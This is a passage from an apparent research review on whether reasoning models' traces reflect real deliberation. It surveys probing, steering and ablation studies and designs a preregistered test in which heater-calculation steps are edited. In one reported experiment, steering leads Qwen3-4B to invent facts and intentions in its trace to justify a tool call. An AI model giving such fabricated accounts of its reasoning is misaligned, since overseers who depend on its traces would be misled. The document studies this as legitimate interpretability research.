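Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations were generally less common when the probe was confident throughout. In R1's MMLU traces, they made up 2.0% of steps in those cases and 4.5% in the rest. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%. This is evidence that expressions of doubt at least partly reflect something inside the model, but the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts is too strong.

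It is less clear whether models express doubt at the moment their answers change. In R1's MMLU traces, a reconsideration was about twice as likely within ten steps of a large shift in the probe's output as at other times. This pattern did not appear on GPQA-Diamond, and the results for GPT-OSS were inconsistent and changed with the size of the window. A model may therefore express doubt more often on questions where its answer is unsettled without doing so when the answer changes.

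If the answer is already settled, the rest of the trace should be unnecessary. Boppana and colleagues tested this by stopping the trace as soon as the probe was confident enough and using the probe's prediction as the answer. They report saving up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. The thresholds they describe in detail save 68% and 50%, each with 97% of R1's original accuracy. By those figures, much of the text is unnecessary on hard questions too, although the part before the cut still matters.

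### Whether a readable answer is a decision

A probe might detect the option the model is about to mention rather than the one it will choose. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using puzzles where the model names several candidates before choosing. They looked at activations just before the model named a wrong candidate for the first time. One probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. Another, trained to predict the final answer from the same activations, was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

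They also replaced the activation before one candidate's name with the activation that preceded another candidate's name. The model then named the other candidate next in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%. In these puzzles, the activation before a name strongly influenced which candidate the model mentioned next but had little visible effect on its conclusion.

Han and colleagues found the reverse on MMLU, which supports *Reasoning Theater*. With thinking on, an attention probe could read Qwen3-8B's final answer much more easily than the next option the model would mention. The final answer was already readable at 40 percentage points above the baseline before any option appeared in the trace. When the model was wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%. Han and colleagues changed the task, the model and the type of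 probe together, so they cannot tell which change reversed the result.

A final answer that can be read inside the model may not be the one the model currently favours. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) makes this point about arithmetic traces, in which the answer the model would give if asked usually became stably correct only near the end. Results can also depend on how a question is worded, as they did in *Committed Before Reasoning*, which used a tool that answers questions about a model's activations in ordinary language.

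#### Choices before the first word

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) combined a probe with steering. They gave two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests with a list of available tools. Before the models had written anything, a probe could usually predict whether they would call a tool. Given one run that ended in a tool call and one that did not, it scored the first higher more than 90% of the time. The probe's accuracy dropped early in the trace, then recovered to nearly 100% by the end. Its first prediction matched its last in more than 80% of cases.

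A probe could predict a model's choice before the model has made it. Some requests in these tests came with no suitable tool, or no tools at all, and the probe could learn to recognise those requests from the prompt. Similarly, a teacher who reads an easy exam question can predict a good student's answer before the student has seen the question.

Steering is stronger evidence. At the highest strength, it reversed the choice in 26–62% of Qwen3-4B's cases and 11–79% of GLM-Z1-9B's, depending on the test and which way the choice changed. Steering along a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. The models therefore use something along the original direction when they choose.

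When steering changed a model's choice, its reasoning trace often contained made-up reasons for the new choice. In one case, the user asked to "play baby Shark", but the only available tool could just set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it could not play the song, but with steering it noted the same mismatch and then set the volume to 100. On one of the two tests, two language models judged the traces from cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool. They agreed on 58 cases, and in 53 of those they found that Qwen3-4B had invented facts or intentions to justify the call.

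But the experiment does not show that the choice was fixed before the trace. The researchers took the steering direction from activations before the trace, then applied it while the model read the prompt and throughout the trace. Steering also worked better in thinking mode, making Qwen3-4B call a tool in 62% of cases with thinking and 29% without. If the trace only justified a fixed choice, this difference would have no obvious explanation. The steering may have worked partly by changing the steps, or the longer text may have given the steering more chances to act. Steering only the last token of the prompt would be a better test.

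A broader study has a similar gap between what it measured and what it concluded. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined nine open models on seven benchmarks. At each step, they converted the model's activations into word probabilities and counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3. This measure agreed with whether the answer had appeared in the text on 61.9% of steps. In the most common mismatch, the model kept writing after the probability had settled. However, a model split evenly between the correct answer and one other would also pass the threshold.

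Li and colleagues then ablated the direction for the correct answer's word, which changed whether the model answered correctly in up to 55% of cases. That figure comes from 20 problems, at the intervention strength that had the largest effect. At higher strengths, the intervention reverses the component along that direction instead of removing it. The effect peaked in the late layers, where suppressing the direction for a word nearly prevents the model from writing it. The experiment shows that the model needs this direction to give the answer, but not that it had decided on the answer earlier.

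### The path through the trace

Another way to study the process is to follow the activations from token to token as a path. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. They used 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability, in which one has to decide whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. They measured how direct each path was:

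$$D = \frac{\text{distance from start to end}}{\text{total length of the path}}$$

A straight path has a directness $D$ of 1. Longer paths tend to be less direct even if nothing else about them differs. Somebody who takes 100 equal steps in random directions will typically end up about 10 steps from the start, so $D$ is about 0.1. With 10,000 steps, $D$ is about 0.01. Models write more on harder problems, so length alone would make their paths less direct on those problems.

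The researchers therefore removed the effect of trace length, much as Arthur did with puzzle length. They then correlated what remained with the problem's difficulty, which they estimated from the results of 32 models. The table gives the median correlation for each group.

| Problems | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
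| Boolean satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Before correcting for length, the figure for reasoning models in programming was −0.73. After the correction, their paths were more direct on harder programming problems than length alone would predict, while those of ordinary models were not. This counts against the idea that reasoning training only makes a model run the same process for longer. But the difference is clear in only one of the three subjects, and it depends on the method of correction. Two of the three alternative corrections produced quite different values for directness. A second measure, of how unevenly the path bends, was more stable, but in programming it remained somewhat related to length.

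Gjølbye and colleagues also found information that a model may not use. Their probes could partly predict a problem's difficulty from the activations, but steering one model along the difficulty direction had no consistent effect on its paths or the length of its traces. Erasing the direction changed the correlation from 0.4829 to 0.4828. This is weaker evidence than the steering, because the researchers erased it from recorded paths rather than a running model. Removing a few of 3,584 directions would also hardly change a path's shape.

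The shape of a path does not reveal what the model computed along it, but labels of the text offer a hint. In the four models trained on R1's output, changes of strategy and expressions of doubt statistically accounted for much of the link between difficulty and directness in programming. Since the labels and the measure of directness come from the same traces, this does not establish that one causes the other.

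### A property that produces the scores

*Reasoning Theater* provides some evidence for the first condition of Borsboom's causal account, that deliberation occurs in the model. On hard questions, R1's final answer mostly can't be read inside the model at the start of the trace but becomes readable as the trace proceeds, so something during the trace makes the answer available.

But nearly all of these probes test for the answer rather than the steps that lead to it. If the answer becomes readable halfway through, the model may have derived it, or it may have retrieved it once the trace contained enough cues, as Kambhampati suggests. In the example of the teacher who has 17 packs of six pens and hands out 40, evidence of deliberation would be an activation that represents the 102 pens before the model answers 62. If researchers changed that activation to represent 96, the answer should become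 56. Steering a choice about tools, or suppressing the word for an answer, changes the outcome without testing whether an intermediate step leads to it. Jia and Mu note that Anthropic's circuit tracing connects activations to computation more directly, but it takes so much labour that researchers have applied it only to individual examples.

The second condition is that more deliberation causes higher scores. To test it, researchers would have to strengthen or weaken deliberation and check whether accuracy on problems with several steps rises or falls with it, while accuracy on recall does not. None of these studies did that. Their tasks are also narrow. Boppana and colleagues' probe predicts one of four letters, and the tool experiments have two outcomes, so neither method applies directly to a proof or a long program.

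The intervention experiments used models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than R1. Outside researchers cannot record the activations of the strongest closed models. In the R1 family, answers to the same questions were readable earliest in the largest model, so a stronger model might have the answers to many GPQA-Diamond questions before its trace begins and need a trace only for problems that R1 cannot solve.

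## Designing a study that could support or refute the claim

Most existing studies test one part of the claim that models deliberate, and they use different models and tasks. A stronger study would test several parts on the same model and questions, and the researchers would decide beforehand which results count against the claim. They might start from the claim "this model deliberates on multi-step science questions".

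### Narrowing the claim

The sentence leaves too much open, including which version of the model it covers and whether the model writes a trace. A testable version is: "In thinking mode, when this release of the model answers new physics and chemistry questions that take three to six calculations, the results it writes in its trace usually determine its answer." This does not cover the next release, other subjects or any resemblance to human thought. The model needs public weights because the researchers will have to edit its traces and record its activations.

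Like Salaudeen and colleagues, Lin (2027) argues in *From Prompts to Constructs* that stronger claims need more evidence. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) turns this principle into a checklist for four uses of a language model: as a research tool, as an object of study whose behaviour researchers describe, as a stand-in for human participants, and as a model of the human mind. The checklist requires experiments on internal mechanisms only for the last use.

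The claim that a model deliberates does not fit any of the four well. It concerns how the model produces its answers, so describing behaviour is not enough, but it does not concern people. The researchers should therefore adopt the requirement for experiments on mechanisms and leave out the comparisons with people.

### Questions on which the explanations disagree

One simple question is how warm 2 kg of water at 20 °C gets if a 500-watt heater runs in it for 168 seconds and no heat escapes. The heater supplies 84,000 joules, which warms the water by 10 degrees, so the answer is 30 °C. The questions in the study itself would be longer, since many models could answer this one without a reasoning trace.

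Before running the model, the researchers write down the answer each explanation predicts. In two of the tests, they change the energy value in the model's trace and let the model continue from there. In another, they change the question so that half the heat escapes, and the model writes a new trace.

| Explanation | Original question | Trace changed to 126,000 J | Trace changed to 84 kJ | Half the heat escapes |
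|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation | 30 °C | 35 °C | 30 °C | 25 °C |
| Recall of a stored answer | 30 °C | 30 °C | 30 °C | 30 °C |
| Surface matching (always the usual heater formula) | 30 °C | 30 °C | 30 °C | 30 °C |
| Verbosity (the model finds the answer without using the trace) | 30 °C | 30 °C | 30 °C | 25 °C |
| Confusion after any edit to the trace | 30 °C | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | 25 °C |

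Every explanation predicts the right answer to the original question, so accuracy on that question cannot distinguish between them. Recall and surface matching make the same predictions throughout, but this doesn't matter here because their predictions differ from those of deliberation.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Accuracy*, turn this kind of check into a formal test. A set of observations can identify a property only if, for any two ways of answering $h$ and $h'$,

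$$\tau(h) \neq \tau(h') \;\Rightarrow\; O(h) \neq O(h')$$

Here $\tau$ is 1 for a way of answering that has the property and 0 for one that lacks it, and $O$ is the set of responses the researchers would see. If the condition fails, collecting more data of the same kind will not help. In their example, an ideal reasoner and six rivals gave identical answers to the unedited logic questions. Two well-chosen observations out of 36 possible ones were enough to tell the ideal reasoner from all six rivals.

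Two were enough only because each of the seven followed a fixed rule without error. A real model might use an altered step on one question and ignore it on the next, so the researchers need to ask many questions and compare rates. The test also covers only the listed rivals.

Luo and colleagues also tested two small open models, which answered 62.0% of the original questions correctly. Only 32.4% of cases met all three of their conditions: the model answered the original correctly, answered correctly again after an edit that changed the correct answer, and kept its answer after a harmless edit. Some of this gap comes from requiring more than one success. If a model were right 62% of the time on both versions of a question, and the two results were unrelated, it would get both right only 38% of the time. The two kinds of edit also looked different, because the harmless ones added a fact and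 the others replaced one. In the heater study, both edits to the trace replace a single quantity.

Questions with numerical answers also reduce the chance of a lucky match. The logic questions had three possible answers, so a model disrupted by the alteration could easily switch to the predicted one, but it would rarely produce exactly 35 °C. A model might still correct the false step 500 × 168 = 126,000 and return to 30 °C, which would look as if the trace had not affected its answer. The researchers should count written corrections separately and choose questions where the altered step is hard to recompute quickly.

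### Two properties and two methods

The researchers then measure both deliberation and recall in two ways, by changing the text and by examining the model's internals. This is a small version of Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix.

| | Changing the text | Looking inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberation | How often the answer matches an altered step in the trace | How often the answer changes to match when researchers find the activations that represent a step and alter them |
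| Recall | How often the model gives the original answer to an altered question | How well a probe can detect the original answer, before the trace begins, when the model reads an altered question |

Researchers could use 50 question templates, half based on well-known textbook problems and half newly written, with 20 sets of numbers for each. Each template would get four scores, two for each of two properties. The two scores for the same property should correlate, and clearly more strongly than scores for different properties. Because the correlations are calculated across templates rather than across models, differences in model size cannot produce them.

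Deliberation and recall may be negatively related, since a model that can recall an answer has less to work out. If the correlation between their measures were close to −1, the measures would form a single scale, and the study would provide no evidence that they measure two properties.

Each score must come from separate runs. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, gave four older models a 13-item consumer survey about product recommendations on Amazon. The answers mostly passed checks of convergent and discriminant validity. But after a random first answer, the models saw all their earlier answers before giving each new one. They could have produced the expected correlations just by staying consistent, so the results are weak evidence that the survey measured anything in them.

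### Matched versions of one model

It is better to compare two versions of the same model, one with reasoning training and one without, than to compare a reasoning model with an unrelated ordinary model. The second comparison mixes the effect of reasoning training with differences in size and knowledge.

For a fair comparison, the version without reasoning training should be one trained to follow instructions rather than a base model, which has only learned to continue text. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) argues that base models are not optimised for correct or valid conclusions, so even their valid ones are by-products of linguistic patterns. A base model's answer might therefore stay the same after a step is altered because the model was not solving the problem in the first place.

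Both versions should answer with and without a trace. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a trace raises the reasoning version's accuracy from 40% to 85% and the ordinary version's from 38% to 60%. Reasoning training then adds 23 points to the benefit of having a trace:

$$(85 - 40) - (60 - 38) = 23$$

This shows only that the trace became more useful. To test whether the model also relies more on its content, the researchers would compare how often each version's answer matches an altered step. With a small model, they could also train a third version on traces swapped between problems, as Valmeekam and colleagues did with mazes. That version would learn the style and length of reasoning traces without learning to connect them to the problem.

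If the ordinary version follows altered steps just as often, the claim about the reasoning version can still be true, but reasoning training would not be what made the model deliberate.

### Deciding what would count against the claim

Researchers can easily rerun a language model with many prompts and settings and report only the ones that worked. Lin recommends registering the plan publicly in two stages. The researchers first register how they will check their measures. Once the measures work, they register the main experiment, including a few primary tests, and label everything else exploratory.

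For the heater study, the registered rules might look like this:

- **Support:** at least 60% of answers match the altered step, and no more than 10% change after the harmless edit.
- **Evidence against:** fewer than 30% of answers match the altered step, or unrelated text of the same length provides at least half the benefit of the real trace.
- **Inconclusive:** anything else.

The exact thresholds are a matter of judgment. But the claim is that written results *usually* determine the answer, so a 20% match rate could not support it, even if it were far above chance.

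The researchers also have to allow for similar questions. With 50 templates and 20 versions of each, they have 1,000 answers, but a model that follows the altered step in one version of a question will probably do so in the others. If $m$ is the number of versions and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same template, the effective number of answers is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

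With a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 answers provide about as much information as 149 independent ones, so the margin of error around a result of 60% is about 8 percentage points instead of 3. Lin cites work showing that ignoring such clusters can make standard errors too small by a factor of three or more. Adding templates would help more than adding versions. Even with many templates, the study would only support a conclusion about this model, because a claim about reasoning models in general needs a sample of models.

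### How much a result should change belief

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a result $E$ on the odds that the model deliberates ($D$) as opposed to recalling answers ($R$):

$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid R)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under each explanation. All the probabilities in the table are invented, and each row starts from a 50% belief that the model deliberates.

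| Result | Probability if the model deliberates | Probability if it recalls | Likelihood ratio | Belief in deliberation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High accuracy on the original questions | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.1 | 53% |
| Most answers match the altered step | 0.70 | 0.05 | 14 | 93% |
| Most answers do not match it | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 24% |

High accuracy barely supports the claim that a model deliberates, because a model that recalls its answers would also be accurate. Answers that match the altered step are much stronger evidence, because a model that recalls its answers would rarely produce them. Answers that don't match the altered step are evidence against the claim, but weaker evidence, because the measure might miss some real deliberation.

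People who start from different beliefs will still disagree for a while. Somebody who gave deliberation a 5% chance would reach 42% after seeing answers match the altered step. The calculation also assumes only two explanations. If a third predicts the same result, the result cannot favour deliberation over that explanation.

#### Studies that share a weakness

It is tempting to multiply the likelihood ratios of several studies. Five studies with a ratio of 3 each would give 243, enough to raise belief from 50% to 99.6%. This is right only if the studies are independent once we assume that one of the explanations is true. Otherwise, the second study's result has to be weighed in the light of the first:

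$$\frac{P(E_1, E_2 \mid D)}{P(E_1, E_2 \mid R)} = \frac{P(E_1 \mid D)}{P(E_1 \mid R)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, D)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, R)}$$

Suppose two studies use the same questions, and a flaw in those questions could make recall look like deliberation. The first study's result is three times as likely if the model deliberates as if it recalls its answers, so it raises belief in deliberation from 50% to 75%. If the model recalls its answers and the first result was misleading, the second very likely will be too, with a probability of, say, 0.90. If the model deliberates, the probability of the second result might be 0.95. The likelihood ratio for the second study is then only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and belief rises to 76%. Treating the studies as independent, each with a ratio of 3, would have raised it to 90%.

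Much of the research on traces overlaps in this way. Several comparisons of trace length with human response times use tasks or data from de Varda and colleagues. Two studies used GPT-4o to label the behaviours in traces. Many experiments use DeepSeek-R1 or smaller models trained on its output. A new study would add most if it used different tasks, data, labellers and reasoning models.

### When a prediction fails

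Suppose only 20% of the answers match the altered step. Under the registered rule, this result counts against the claim. Defenders of the claim could question the measure, because the model may have noticed the false number and silently corrected it. They could also question the theory, because a deliberating model might keep several versions of a result and not depend on the one in the text. Or they could accept that the model does not deliberate on these questions.

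A prediction follows from several assumptions together, so its failure does not show which of them is false. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. Freiesleben thinks that researchers who study language models should often doubt the benchmark first, because methods for designing benchmarks are immature. This is reasonable, but it makes it easy for people to protect a claim they like by blaming the benchmark for unwelcome results. The same flaws in the benchmark would also be a reason to doubt results that support the claim.

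The researchers can reduce the problem by testing the measure on models when they already know whether the model uses its trace. In one check, they train a small model on problems where the answer depends on a random number that appears only in the trace. In another, they put the final answer in the prompt and train a model to copy it, whatever its trace contains. The measure should show that the first model uses its trace and the second does not. If it passes both checks, a failure in the main experiment is less likely to come from a faulty measure.

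#### A limit on repairs

Endless repair of theories is a familiar problem in psychology. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, Meehl (1978) complained that theories in its "soft" areas tend to be neither refuted nor corroborated, and disappear when people lose interest. He partly blamed excessive reliance on significance testing. Most abilities of language models correlate positively, so a prediction that two scores will do so is easy to confirm. Predicting that the answer will change from 30 °C to exactly 35 °C is much riskier.

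Meehl later proposed conditions for repairing a theory after a failure. According to *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), a summary of his 1990 paper of the same name, a theory is worth repairing if it has already made precise and unexpected predictions. The repair should leave the theory's core unchanged, follow from that core, and lead to something new.

The core claim in the heater study is that intermediate steps determine the answer. A defender who thinks the model silently corrected the false number can propose a new test. After the model has written the energy, the researchers remove the heater's power and running time from the text so that the model can no longer redo the calculation. If the defender's explanation is right, most answers should now change to 35 °C. But a defender who says only that the model deliberates in a way that no edit can reveal makes no new prediction.

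A registered rule could allow one repair to the measure, tested on new questions. If the repaired measure fails too, the researchers report that the claim has failed for this model and task. Someone may later find a better measure, but until then the failure should stay on the record.

### What published proposals leave out

Lin's workflow covers more of this process than the other proposals, especially the statistics, but it is a tutorial with no new data. Its worked example concerns "LLM selfhood", which Lin sensibly renames "self-referential response consistency". In one item, a user asks about quantum entanglement, which could refer to physics, a metaphor or a film, and the model is asked what it would do first. This seems to measure how a model handles ambiguous requests more than anything about a self. In another version, the model is asked about its "default behavior", although Lin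 recommends avoiding abstract self-reports.

Lin also advises researchers to rename or refine a construct that fails validation. This can prevent exaggerated claims, but researchers can also keep revising the construct indefinitely as it fails. If a measure of deliberation fails and researchers rename it "trace consistency", they should still report that it failed as a measure of deliberation.

Other proposals focus on the process that leads to an answer. Doleh and Chinnam (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Assessment for AI Cognition (MAAC)*, define nine aspects of this process, such as memory integration and complexity handling. They make seven predictions about how scores on these aspects will correlate, giving a direction and a minimum size for each. They have not yet tested these predictions, and they acknowledge that language models would do the scoring and that a single general factor might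 dominate.

That last possibility is more serious than Doleh and Chinnam suggest. Six of their seven predictions are positive correlations, and the strictest requires a correlation of at least 0.60. If all nine scores loaded at 0.8 on one general factor, every pair would correlate at 0.64. All six predictions would come true, and no pair would reach 0.85, the level at which Doleh and Chinnam would treat two aspects as the same. Only the seventh prediction, a negative correlation between knowledge transfer and hallucination control, would fail. A study would need to compare their predictions with those of rival explanations.

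Nwadike and colleagues propose measuring the share of changes to a trace that alter the answer as expected, which comes closer to the heater study. However, they also count an expected drop in accuracy as success. A confusing edit could lower accuracy even if the model was not using the edited step, so requiring a particular new answer is safer.

They also propose measuring accuracy at several limits on trace length and averaging the results, which rewards models that need fewer steps. This average cannot separate deliberation from recall. Suppose a model that recalls answers scores 80% at each of four limits, while one that works them out scores 20%, 50%, 80% and 90%. The averages are 80% and 60%, so the model that recalls answers scores higher. The change in accuracy as the limit rises is more informative, particularly if researchers compare it for familiar and new questions.

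### Hidden traces and short-lived models

Outsiders could not run the heater study on the strongest closed models because the companies keep the raw traces private. Summaries are a poor substitute because they may leave out wrong turns and repetition or make the steps look more orderly than they were. Changing a number in a summary also tests nothing, because the model produced its answer from the original trace.

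Outsiders can change the question even without the traces. In the heater example, an answer of 25 °C when half the heat escapes would count against recall and surface matching. But a model could reach that answer without using its trace, so this test cannot show that the written steps matter.

A company could keep the traces private by running the registered study itself, or by letting outside researchers submit code that edits the traces and returns only the counts. Readers would then have to trust that the company ran the code on the model it sells and reported every result, so an independent auditor with access would be better.

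Models also change faster than researchers can validate claims about them. Lin cites a study that found GPT-4's performance differed substantially between its March and June 2023 versions. Companies can update a model without changing its name, and its answers can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Researchers therefore need to record the exact version, settings and date, and keep the complete outputs. If the model's weights are public, others can rerun the experiment on the same model years later.

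A result for one model release may not hold for the next, but the design can be reused. Nwadike and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers publish a program that generates new questions and another that checks the steps. For the heater study, the question generator should create new templates as well as new numbers, because the published templates may end up in the next model's training data.
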